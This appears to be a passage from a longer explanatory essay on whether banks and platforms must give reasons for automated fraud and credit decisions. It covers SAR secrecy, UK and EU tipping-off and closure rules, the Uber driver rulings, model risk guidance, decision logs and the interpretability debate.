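US banks must report certain suspected crimes to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that handles financial crime, in a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Secrecy Act prohibits them from telling the customer about the report or revealing anything that would show it exists. A leak could alert a suspect or endanger the people who filed the report, and banks might file fewer reports if they expected leaks.

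On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators clarified what banks may still say. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) relies on an existing regulation, under which the secret does not include "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents" behind a report. A bank may therefore discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions with the customer. It may also say that it intends to close her account over suspected fraud. The agencies list other communications that would not typically reveal a report:

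- telling a customer that a delay or restriction on her account may relate to suspected fraud;
- explaining that the bank rejected a deposit because it suspected a counterfeit cheque;
- asking about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money;
- warning her about fraud schemes in which she may be taking part, knowingly or not.

A bank could write, "We are closing your account because we suspect that the $4,800 cheque you paid in on 3 September was counterfeit." It could not add that it had reported the cheque to FinCEN. If the customer asked whether it had filed a report, the bank should give everyone the same refusal to answer. If it said "no" to customers it had not reported, the others could infer from its refusal to answer that it had reported them.

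A customer who knows the reporting rules may infer from the facts that a report exists. FinCEN and the other agencies accept this. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* interprets their position to mean that the customer's inference is not in itself an unauthorised disclosure.

The statement permits explanations but does not require them. It does not change the law or set new supervisory expectations, and banks are to consider each case separately. A bank that writes only "we have decided to close your account" still complies with the secrecy rule.

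### Fear of liability

Some banks had been more secretive than the law required. The agencies wrote the statement after respondents to a 2025 consultation on payment fraud asked what bank staff could tell customers. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) concludes that staff can probably say more than some institutions had thought. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) says the statement was a response to confusion that the agencies apparently considered unnecessary.

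Confusion is probably not the only reason banks say little. Revealing a SAR can bring criminal penalties, a false accusation of fraud can lead to a defamation claim, and a written reason can become evidence in a discrimination case. A bank that stays silent faces few of these risks, while the customer bears most of the harm. The joint statement should reduce the fear of breaching SAR secrecy, but it does not protect banks from the other claims, so cautious lawyers may still advise them to say little.

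### Tipping off in the UK and the EU

British law makes it an offence to "tip off" a suspect. Under section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank employees must not disclose that someone has made a money-laundering report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Employees can go to prison for this, so they have a personal reason to avoid even harmless explanations.

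The EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has sent or will send information about her to the authorities, or that a money-laundering analysis is under way or may follow. A European bank therefore has to be more careful than an American one while it is still looking into a case. It can ask for a payslip or an invoice, as banks do in routine checks, but it probably cannot tell the customer that it is analysing the account for money laundering.

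### Reasons for closing an account in the UK

Until 2026, British payment law let a bank close an account on two months' notice without explaining why. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) changed this for open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must now give at least 90 days' notice, with reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. It must also explain how to complain, including any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Customers with older contracts are still entitled only to two months' notice.

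A bank need not send any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account, or will use it, in connection with a serious crime. The same exception applies if the bank cannot complete its identity checks on the customer. If the customer gave false information to open the account, the bank can skip the 90 days' notice but must normally still explain the closure. Bird & Bird's *Sit up and give notice* summarises the main exception as freeing firms from giving a reason where they suspect financial crime. A bank may still give one if this would not tip off the customer.

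The government first proposed a stricter test, which required the bank to have a reasonable belief that a serious crime was involved. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) records that the government lowered the threshold to suspicion after the industry objected. The change could matter a great deal for automated flags. In the earlier example, only 13.8% of flagged payments were fraudulent, so a flag alone would hardly justify believing that a payment was fraudulent. If a flag alone were enough for reasonable suspicion, a bank could close flagged customers' accounts without giving reasons, and about 86 of every 100 customers affected would be honest.

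The exception can also undermine the secrecy it is meant to protect. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts, 200 of them over suspected serious crime, and gives those 200 customers no explanation. Another 100 of the 1,000 customers get none either, mostly because they have older contracts. A customer given no reason then has a two-in-three chance of being a suspect. If the 100 falls to 20, that chance rises to 91%. Because British banks must report suspected money laundering, she could reasonably guess that a report exists too. A bank would reveal less if it told every customer the basic facts of the transactions that worried it, where the law allowed.

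These rules apply only when a bank ends the contract. The new notice therefore does not cover a customer whose account is frozen for three weeks, though she may suffer more than one who gets 90 days to find another bank.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticised the European Commission's proposal for the Act for giving the people affected no right to an explanation. The final Act includes one in Article 86, but only for decisions based on high-risk systems. A borrower could use that article to ask about an AI system's part in a refusal once the high-risk rules apply, but a customer whose account a fraud model had frozen would have to rely on the GDPR.

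### Drivers accused of fraud in Amsterdam

Companies other than banks have also tried to keep their fraud detection secret. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts and their income after Uber accused them of fraud.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber told these drivers that they had broken its terms by committing fraud, but did not speak to them first. Uber claimed that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The court found no evidence that the team's role was much more than symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court took a different view of one driver's case, because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation.

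Both companies argued that they could withhold information about their fraud-detection algorithms because it was a trade secret and could help people evade detection. The court rejected this argument, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Metikoš explains that the court considered complete silence unnecessary and disproportionate, since the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information. They had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

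Such an explanation might read, "We mainly considered how often you cancelled trips after accepting them, and gave less weight to your routes." The driver could then show that passengers had asked him to cancel, but he would not learn how many cancellations trigger a flag.

In the case the drivers won, the court held that the right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and Metikoš notes that the court rejected one driver's request. He objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. On the court's reading, a bank could add a genuine human review and then owe the customer no explanation under this right. She might get a better decision but still not know why she lost her account. The CJEU's later SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap if the reviewer draws strongly on the score.

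Getting the explanation also took time. *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023) describes the continuing dispute as being over the automated flags that triggered Uber's reviews. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying with the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

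A specific reason might have helped drivers contest the suspensions for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber in 2026. Uber's software suspended some drivers on suspicion of taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete (Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A driver who knew which trip had raised suspicion could point to a closed road, for example, but one who knew only that Uber suspected fraud would have to defend every trip he had made. The fine concerned practices between 2018 and 2022. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has since changed them and has appealed.

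### How much a reason teaches a fraudster

Suppose a bank flags transfers of more than £500 to anyone the customer has added as a payee within the past 24 hours. If the bank explained the rule in full, a thief with access to someone's account could avoid the flag by sending £490 or waiting a day. If it wrote just "we stopped your transfer of £800 because you added this payee today", the thief, who already knew the amount and the payee, would learn only that the bank considers new payees risky, which he probably expected.

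A persistent thief could still find the threshold by testing different amounts. If he knew it was below £1,024, he could try £512 and then halve the remaining range after each result. Five attempts would narrow the range to £32. He risks losing the account with each attempt, so withholding the reason slows him down, but it protects the rule less than a bank might suppose. Under British payment law, a bank that stops a customer's card must normally give its reasons, unless this would compromise reasonable security measures or be unlawful.

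The earlier fraud queue allows a rough comparison, at the same costs of $80 for rejecting an honest payment and $300 for letting a fraud through. If better reasons let customers clear 10% of the queue's 4,995 honest payments, the bank would gain about $40,000, and about 133 extra successful frauds would cancel out that gain. But a fraudster who discovers a weakness can reuse it. If each one made 20 more successful payments, seven fraudsters would be enough to cancel out the gain.

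### Should banks have to explain?

One argument for a duty to explain is that a wrongly frozen account may cost the customer her rent money but cost the bank little, so the bank has too little reason to look for its mistakes. If she knows which payment led to the freeze, she can supply evidence that the bank lacks. HM Treasury also expects longer notice and better reasons to help customers challenge closures or find another provider. Complaint figures are a poor check on banks that don't give reasons, because a customer who doesn't know what the bank suspects has less to complain about.

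Banks reply that giving reasons would help criminals, who would study them more closely than other customers do. Banks would also have to write far more explanations. HM Treasury estimates that the British closure rules will cost all payment providers together £76.1 million over ten years. That is modest, but it covers only understanding the rules and updating policies and systems. It does not include fraud that better-informed criminals might commit, and the rules exempt the cases in which banks most fear this.

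The banks' security argument is strong for withholding thresholds, weights and links to other people's accounts, but weak for withholding facts about the customer's own transactions, which she already knows whether or not she is honest. A duty to disclose those facts, except where this would tip off a suspect, would answer most of the banks' objection. The duty would also have to rule out stock phrases such as "unusual activity".

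### Graded disclosure in three cases

Under graded disclosure, a bank tells the customer less than it tells its own reviewer, and an independent body can inspect what the bank withholds. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets is similar. The table applies this approach to three invented British cases.

| Case | Customer | Reviewer | Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked card payment | The payment, the unusual feature and how to confirm it | Also the score, its main factors and the card's history | Also how often the rule stops honest payments |
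| Frozen salary account | The payments in question, the documents needed and the date of the next review | Also the full alert and the results of any checks | Also a timeline and any legal bar on releasing the money |
| Customer wrongly listed as a money mule | The listing, who made it, when it expires and the payment behind it | Also links to other accounts and the victim's statement | All the evidence that the law allows, including what the customer cannot see |

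In the first case, a cardholder orders a laptop for £640 to her sister's address, and the bank blocks the payment. It sends a message to her registered phone:

> We stopped a payment of £640 to a computer shop because you have not used this delivery address before. If you made the payment, please confirm it in the app and try again.

If a thief placed the order, he learns almost nothing, because the message goes to the cardholder and the shop's terminal or website can show only "declined". This fails if the thief also controls the cardholder's phone or has tricked her into making the payment herself. To guard against the second case, the bank could add a warning about common scams. An ombudsman would rarely need to examine a single blocked payment, but could ask how many honest customers the address rule had stopped and how long they had waited.

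In the second case, a woman's first salary from a new employer, £2,600, arrives on a Monday. The same day she sends £1,900 to her new landlord, and software freezes her account because money mules also pass money on quickly. The bank could write:

> We have restricted your account because £2,600 arrived from a new payer on Monday and £1,900 left the same day. Please send us a payslip and your tenancy agreement. We will review them within one working day of receiving them.

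This tells her what to send without revealing how fast money must leave an account to trigger a freeze. The bank promises to review her case by a certain time but not to release her money, because a report to the authorities might prevent the release even after she has sent the documents. If it promised a release and then missed the deadline without explanation, she could guess that a report had been made. The employee who answers her calls does not need to know whether a report exists, and can't accidentally reveal it if he doesn't know. The reviewer who decides whether to lift the freeze needs the full file. If the freeze lasted for weeks, an ombudsman could check whether the law had required the delay or the bank had failed to read her payslip.

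In the third case, a student sells his bicycle online for £900. The buyer pays with money from a fraud victim's account, and the student moves £850 of it to his savings. His bank closes the account and lists him as a suspected mule in a database that other banks check. If the bank tells him nothing, he may discover the listing only after several other banks have refused him, and he will not know that the bicycle sale led to it.

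The bank's silence does the most harm in this case, because the fraud listing affects him at every other bank. But the bank also has more serious security concerns than in the other cases, since a real mule could invent a bicycle sale. If the law on tipping off allows it, the bank could tell him about the £900 payment and the listing while withholding the victim's name and any links to other suspects. He could reply with his advertisement and his messages to the buyer. A reviewer who had not made the listing could then check whether the advertisement was online before the money arrived, which most mules would find hard to fake afterwards.

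If the reviewer rejects this evidence, the student needs an ombudsman who can also read the victim's statement and judge whether it suggests the student knew about the fraud. The ombudsman might find that the bank had good evidence about the payment but none about the student's intentions. If the bank then removes the listing, it should also tell the banks that refused him, because they won't necessarily check again.

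## Documentation for supervisors compared with reasons for people

An ombudsman examines one customer's complaint, such as the student's about being listed as a money mule. A banking supervisor wants to know whether the bank's fraud model works acceptably for all its customers. The supervisor looks for much of the answer in the model file, the documents that record how the bank built, tested and uses the model. A bank can keep an excellent file and still send customers useless reasons, or give clear reasons for decisions that rest on a bad rule.

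### What a model file contains

Model risk management is a bank's set of internal rules for documenting, validating and monitoring its models. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out detailed expectations for it in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

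The invented lender's file on its scorecard might include these entries:

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for personal loans; not for mortgages |
| Data | 60,000 past loans, with each borrower's bureau record on the day of application |
| Assumptions | The four factors do not interact, and future applicants will resemble past borrowers |
| Validation | On 15,000 later loans, the scorecard predicted that 4.0% would default, and 4.1% did |
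| Performance by group | Approval and default rates for each age band |
| Monitoring | Monthly check of average points and of decisions that staff overrode |
| Known limits | Unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history |

The 2011 guidance calls for most of this, but not for results by customer group. A lender needs those results to know whether, for example, its model works worse for younger applicants.

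Validation checks that a model performs as expected. Under the guidance, people with no stake in the result should generally do it. They examine the model's design and the evidence for it, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. One form of this comparison, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The copy of the guidance from the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer, states that the purpose is "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

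This file contains nothing about the applicant who scored 145. She could learn from it that recent credit applications generally predict default, but not that two of the three applications on her record were someone else's. Back-testing is also least informative about rejected applicants like her, because the lender can compare predictions with repayments only for the borrowers it approved.

Validators check data, but they can miss rare errors. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 300 people because the bureau has mixed up their files. A validator who checks 200 applications at random has a 55% chance of finding none of the 300. Many of the 300 would recognise the mistake at once if the lender showed them the data it held on them.

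### Explainability in American, British and Canadian guidance

The 2011 guidance does not use the words "explainability" or "interpretability". It lists developers, users, control and compliance staff, and supervisors as the people documentation serves, but it does not list customers.

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law.

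The new guidance mentions interpretability once, as one way to assess a model's design when examining the underlying theory is less practical. The passage on documentation has shrunk to two sentences, on matters such as continuity of operations and tracking recommendations. The regulators now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences generally. Neither the new guidance nor the 2011 version requires a bank to explain anything to a customer.

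The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a language model that decides loan applications or writes refusal letters. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the regulators promised to request information about banks' use of AI "in the near future".

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, applies its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The principles took effect in May 2024, and the PRA has since made what it calls low-impact amendments (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). The principles cover banks and building societies that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so many smaller lenders fall outside them.

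The PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and interpretability as how easily they can predict what it will do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define the two terms roughly the other way round. A bank may consider both when it rates a model's complexity, and that rating helps determine how rigorously it validates the model. The bank can therefore examine a model more closely because it is hard to explain, without giving customers any more explanation.

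Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives explainability the most attention. After firms and others asked for more guidance on it during a consultation, OSFI added some for several stages of a model's life. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, a firm that plans to use an advanced model should consider how much explainability it needs. The explainability requirements may depend on the potential impact on customers, and independent reviewers should confirm that the model's outputs are appropriately explainable.

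When a firm starts using a model, OSFI also expects it to communicate "explanatory outputs to the appropriate stakeholders". OSFI defines model stakeholders as those involved in a model's lifecycle, use and governance, such as its users and the legal team, so a refused applicant does not fit the definition. However, OSFI's *Backgrounder* acknowledges that model risks can affect consumer protection.

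Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise found that such guidelines do not explicitly cover duties to customers, whose rights to reasons come from other laws, such as Regulation B and the GDPR. A bank can therefore leave the model file to its risk department and the letters to its compliance department, with nobody responsible for checking that they match.

### One decision, three sets of questions

The table sets the three audiences side by side. The times are typical rather than fixed by any rule.

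| Audience | Question asked | Scope | Evidence accepted | Time available | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Why did this go against me, and was it a mistake? | One case | The data used about her, and reasons she can compare with her own records | Minutes for a blocked payment, weeks for a loan | She disputes the wrong item, or follows the reasons and is refused again |
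| Reviewer | Should I overturn this decision? | One case | Facts that she can verify, including some the model lacked | About a minute for a payment, longer for a loan | She releases honest and fraudulent payments at the same rate |
| Supervisor | Is the model sound and lawful? | Whole model | Validation reports, outcomes by group and samples of decisions | Weeks or months | Errors or unfair patterns persist without the firm noticing |

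### A validated model with one reason for everyone

Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year with a boosted-tree model. Independent validators have approved the model, and its predictions closely match the defaults that follow. Every refusal letter gives the same reason, "insufficient credit history".

An investigation then finds that length of credit history was a principal reason for only 8,000 of the refusals. The other 12,000 letters were false, and many of the 8,000 were incomplete because they left out other principal reasons. An applicant with a 20-year-old account might realise the letter was wrong, but one with a short history would probably believe it, even if her card utilisation had counted for far more.

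The validators may have done everything their task required. They tested whether the scores predicted default, and they did. The fault arose after scoring, when the lender prepared the letter, as allegedly happened at Earnest when employees chose reasons from an incomplete menu.

A careful validator could still have caught the problem under the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided a model into components for inputs, processing and reporting, and expected banks to validate all three. The reporting component turns the model's estimates into "useful business information", which suggests internal reports, but a bank could reasonably count refusal letters as part of it. The validator would then recompute the reasons for a sample of refusals and compare them with the letters. Even counting how often each reason appeared would have raised suspicion, since a model with dozens of inputs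 is unlikely to refuse 20,000 people for the same reason.

### A clear rule that nobody has tested

Another lender refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years. It writes to one applicant:

> We refused your application because you have lived at your address for 14 months. We require at least 24.

She can check the figure, correct it if it is wrong, or apply again in ten months. The stated reason is close to ideal as an explanation of why the lender refused her.

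But nobody at the lender has checked whether the rule predicts default. Suppose 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants have lived at their address for less than two years, and 5.2% of them would default, compared with 5.0% of the others. The rule avoids 156 defaults by turning away 2,844 people who would have repaid. If the lender had instead refused 3,000 of the longer-term residents at random, it would have avoided about 150 defaults. The rule is almost useless, and it probably affects young renters most.

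The applicant cannot learn any of this from her letter, and a clear letter may discourage her from objecting. In the FCA's experiment, participants who saw the algorithm's decision rule were less likely to challenge flawed logic.

Model risk guidance may not help her either. The Federal Reserve's 2026 definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to have documented controls over such rules, and to consider treating them more like models if they are both important and complex. The residence rule is important but very simple. A bank's controls might confirm that the software applies the 24-month minimum correctly, without anyone asking why the minimum exists.

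The Canadian definition is broader. It includes judgemental assumptions used to process input data and generate results, so a rule based on a manager's belief that people who move often are bad risks might count as a model. The lender would then have to identify the rule and assess its risk. If the lender rated the risk as negligible, it could exempt the rule from most further requirements.

### Patterns that no single reason reveals

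Model files can still help customers, because a supervisor can use them to find problems that no customer could. Suppose one card issuer starts reporting repayments two months late, so its customers appear to owe more than they do. The lender would accurately give high utilisation as the reason for refusing them, but monitoring would show average utilisation among that issuer's customers jumping from 35% to 60% in a month. The lender could then correct the data for all of them, including those who would never have complained. If applicants had to find and dispute the errors themselves, most of the wrong refusals would probably stand.

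Records also let someone with more power than the customer hold the firm to account, as the Massachusetts attorney general did with Earnest. The 2011 guidance gave validators a similar role inside a bank. If they found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was to stop using it or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were resolved. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for its overall management of model risk. By contrast, a customer who wins a dispute usually changes only the decision in her own case.

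The weakness of this argument is that the bank writes the file, and the guidance is largely concerned with the bank's own losses. Suppose a lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. Wrongly refusing 13 good applicants would cost it $3,900, less than one default. Validators who measured only financial risk would have little reason to object to a model that often refused good applicants. The Federal Reserve and OCC themselves warned in 2011 that staff who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them.

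A supervisor who cares about wrong refusals therefore has to ask for evidence of them. For example, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants who fall just short of the pass mark and record how many repay. This would cost the lender some money in defaults, but it would provide evidence that back-testing leaves out.

### A log of every decision

A decision log would connect the model file to the individual case. It records each decision in enough detail for the firm to run the same data through the same version of the model again.

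Existing guidance contains pieces of this. The FDIC copy of the 2011 text calls for banks to log all changes to a model's code and to analyse the cases in which staff override the model. The OSFI guideline expects firms to record the version of each significant model and the date they put it into use, and to keep retired models for a set period. With these records, an examiner could establish which scorecard the lender was using on 3 March, but not what data it had about a particular applicant that day. To replay her refusal, the lender would also need to have saved:

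- her data as they stood at the time, with the source and date of each item;
- the pass mark and any fixed rules in force;
- the score, the action taken and when it took effect;
- the reasons, the comparison group behind them and the letter she received;
- any reviewer's decision and the grounds for it.

The invented applicant's bureau file showed an outdated card balance and two applications that were not hers. When the lender replays her case with the saved data, it should get 145 again. Any other score would mean that the record was incomplete or that someone had altered it. The lender then enters the correct balance, removes the two applications and gets 202, which is above the pass mark of 200, so the bad data caused the refusal. The lender can reconsider her application under the rules that applied when she made it, even if it has since changed the scorecard.

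The log would help the applicant by showing which balance the lender used and when the bureau recorded it. A fraud reviewer could see what information the model had about a payment and look for what was missing, such as a recent change of address. Once the bank learned which payments were legitimate, it could use the log to calculate each reviewer's two override rates.

A supervisor could sample the log without waiting for complaints. If she drew 500 refusals at random from the lender that always wrote "insufficient credit history" and recomputed the reasons, she would find about 300 false letters. She could also repeat the calculation with a different comparison group.

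Keeping old software in working order for years would be harder than storing the data. If a fraud model used 300 inputs of eight bytes each, the inputs for a million payments would fill only about 2.4 gigabytes. A lender that bought its model would also need the supplier's agreement to keep the old software running. A large store of personal data would do more harm if it leaked, so the firm would have to limit who could read it and delete entries after a set time.

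Access to the log could follow the graded disclosure described earlier for fraud cases. If a language model made the decisions, the firm would have to save each original answer and rerun the case many times to see how often the model gave the same answer.

A firm that feared a lawsuit might also be tempted to rewrite its log. To guard against this, it could send an outside auditor a daily hash of the log, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The auditor could later confirm that the entries were unchanged without having held any customer's data.

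Even an accurate and complete log records only what the firm did. The lender with the residence rule could replay all 3,000 refusals perfectly but would still need repayment data to discover that the rule was almost useless.

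## Should a model that cannot give reasons decide alone?

A lender can log every input to a complex model and replay a refusal exactly, but still be unable to tell the applicant why the model refused her. Some people conclude that such a model should not decide alone, meaning that its output should not take effect on a customer before a human has judged the case. Their argument has three premises:

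1. A firm owes a usable reason to anyone on whom it imposes a serious adverse decision.
2. A model that cannot state its reasons cannot supply a usable one, even with added explanation methods.
3. No other safeguard does the same work.

If all three are true, such a model should not decide alone where much is at stake. The lender could still use it to rank applications for staff. The CFPB went further in its 2022 circular, now withdrawn, and took the view that a creditor that could not give reasons could not lawfully use the model to refuse credit at all.

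### What firms owe the people they refuse

In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh bases a duty to explain on "informed self-advocacy", by which she means the ability to have a say in the rules, to plan how to meet them, and to get mistakes or unfairness corrected. A borrower is planning when she pays down a credit card before applying, and seeking a correction when she disputes a false entry in her credit bureau file. Vredenburgh limits the duty to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Private firms can qualify if they distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life, as lenders often do.

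One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the employers had used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with that evidence, and would have needed the employers to say why they thought the test was relevant to the job. By the same reasoning, a lender that scores applicants on their school's default rate should explain why it considers that rate a fair guide to them.

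The explanations Vredenburgh calls for are more general than a usable reason. Firms would describe their rules in general terms, justify them, and give people free access to experts who could help. *The Right to Explanation* cites an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to people with irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their notices without an explanation of their own case, because the fault lay in the rule. The invented applicant, whose bureau file contained two loan applications that were not hers, would also need to see her own data. Vredenburgh accepts that firms owe more personal explanations where credit matters more to people's lives.

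In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base a similar right on trust between businesses and the people whose data they use. They reject the idea that consent is a single, completed transaction. On their approach, a borrower who agreed to a credit check still has a claim to know what the lender later did with the result.

### Accuracy as an alternative

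Critics answer that firms owe people accurate decisions, and that explanations matter much less. They often compare lending with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a plausible explanation for why removing as much breast tissue as possible should stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed it was false. If a patient is better off with a treatment that works than with one her doctor can explain, perhaps a borrower is better off with the model that makes the fewest mistakes.

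The comparison with medicine is weaker for credit. Researchers in a clinical trial see what happens to patients with and without the drug, but a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. Doctors and patients also mostly want the same result, while a lender may prefer refusing several applicants who would repay to approving one who would default. A model can therefore be accurate enough for the lender and still refuse many people who would have repaid.

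Improving a model's accuracy and giving reasons for its decisions tend to fix different mistakes. If an applicant's file includes someone else's loan applications, a more accurate model will still score her on the wrong data. She may be the only person who can spot the error, and a reason can help her find it.

Suppose an interpretable model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and a more accurate, opaque one wrongly refuses 900. If nobody can successfully dispute the opaque model's refusals, the interpretable model leaves fewer people wrongly refused once more than 100 of its 1,000 get their refusals overturned. In the earlier example of data errors, between 51 and 102 of 1,000 people did so, depending on how many checked their files and recognised the error. At those rates, the opaque model would usually be better, but if it cut wrong refusals by only 3%, the interpretable model would be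 better.

### The charge of a double standard

Human lending decisions are hard to understand too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) quote a researcher who says a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-groomed young applicant than to a dishevelled one. The checker may not realise this, and may sincerely give some other reason. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. People usually justify a decision in a few sentences that name the most important consideration. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should take the same form, and that details of a network's internal structure would rarely help anyone.

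The Psychologist reports that a research team reached similar conclusions. The team considers it impractical, and perhaps harmful to society, to hold algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate humans. The magazine points out that this argument holds only if the algorithms really are more accurate, which their developers would have to show.

The objection that models are held to a higher standard than people does little to weaken the claim that firms owe people usable reasons. A usable reason is also short and doesn't describe a model's internal structure, and US credit law already requires the same of human loan officers. But the objection does weaken the case for handing every serious decision to a human. A loan officer who misremembers why she refused someone gives the applicant a false reason, just as a language model does when its explanation doesn't reflect how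 it reached its decision. Involving a loan officer helps only if she can find the model's mistakes or give a true reason for her own decision.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms in some cases. They discuss a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would not have helped them. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people bear more responsibility for what software does because they can inspect and change it more easily than a brain.

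In lending, this argument mostly supports giving supervisors more information. An applicant can dispute a refusal with the statement "our records show three recent loan applications". A supervisor needs to know that the lender's system is designed to count three inquiries about one car loan as three separate loans.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models have no reasons that anyone could put into words. For example, a network that recognises dogs might rely on a complicated arithmetic combination of pixel colours. An explanation tool could offer an approximate description, but nobody could check whether it was faithful, because nobody knows what the combination means. This argument applies less clearly to credit models, whose inputs are mostly named quantities, such as card utilisation. A lender can change an applicant's utilisation in a copy of the record and see how the score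 changes. The argument applies better to fraud networks that learn directly from sequences of raw transactions. Günther and Kasirzadeh present the stricter standard as a default that other considerations can override.

### Interpretable models and the accuracy gap

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite it for the point that SHAP and LIME can misrepresent the models they describe. If a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, the lender could use the explanation as its model. When the two differ, the lender will give some applicants the wrong reasons for their refusal.

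Suppose a lender explains its network with a short set of rules that reproduces 95% of the network's 20,000 refusals. The rules would have approved the other 1,000 applicants, so they cannot explain why the lender refused them. Even for the remaining 19,000, the rules may rely on different factors from the network. Vredenburgh would still let firms decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that are approximately true. Such rules may be good enough for someone who wants to understand the lender's general policy, but they are a poor basis for disputing a single refusal.

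However, a firm can sometimes get a usable reason from an opaque model. If a lender reruns the model and finds that it would have approved an applicant at 25% utilisation, that counterfactual is true of the model, however complex it is. The counterfactual has the limits described earlier, and it is harder to establish for a language model whose answers vary. The reasons a firm can establish by testing therefore depend on the model, and a firm should test a model before calling it unexplainable.

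An interpretable model avoids most of these problems, but it may be less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues write that deep networks tend to outperform more readable methods, though the works they cite date from 2009 and 2013. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues agree that complex models can perform better, but cite a 2023 view from OSFI and the Global Risk Institute that they do not always do so. They also cite a 2025 proposal by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues to make a model both more interpretable and better at predicting defaults by constraining its internal logic during training.

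A less readable model can also be less accurate. In the LendingClub study described earlier, three language models predicted repayment worse than boosted trees did. That comparison does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by replacing boosted trees with a scorecard. The loss is probably smaller for credit than for fraud, because a bureau file consists of meaningful summary figures, while signs of fraud may be in the order and timing of payments.

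Even a small difference in accuracy can matter to a lender. Suppose a lender approves 70,000 of 100,000 applicants. With an interpretable model, 4.0% of the approved borrowers default, and with an opaque one, 3.8% do. The opaque model replaces 140 borrowers who would default with 140 who repay. At $4,000 lost on each default and $300 earned on each repaid loan, the lender gains $602,000. If it passed all of that on to the borrowers who repaid, each would save about $9. The 140 people who get loans only under the opaque model benefit much more, but the 30,000 refused applicants get worse explanations.

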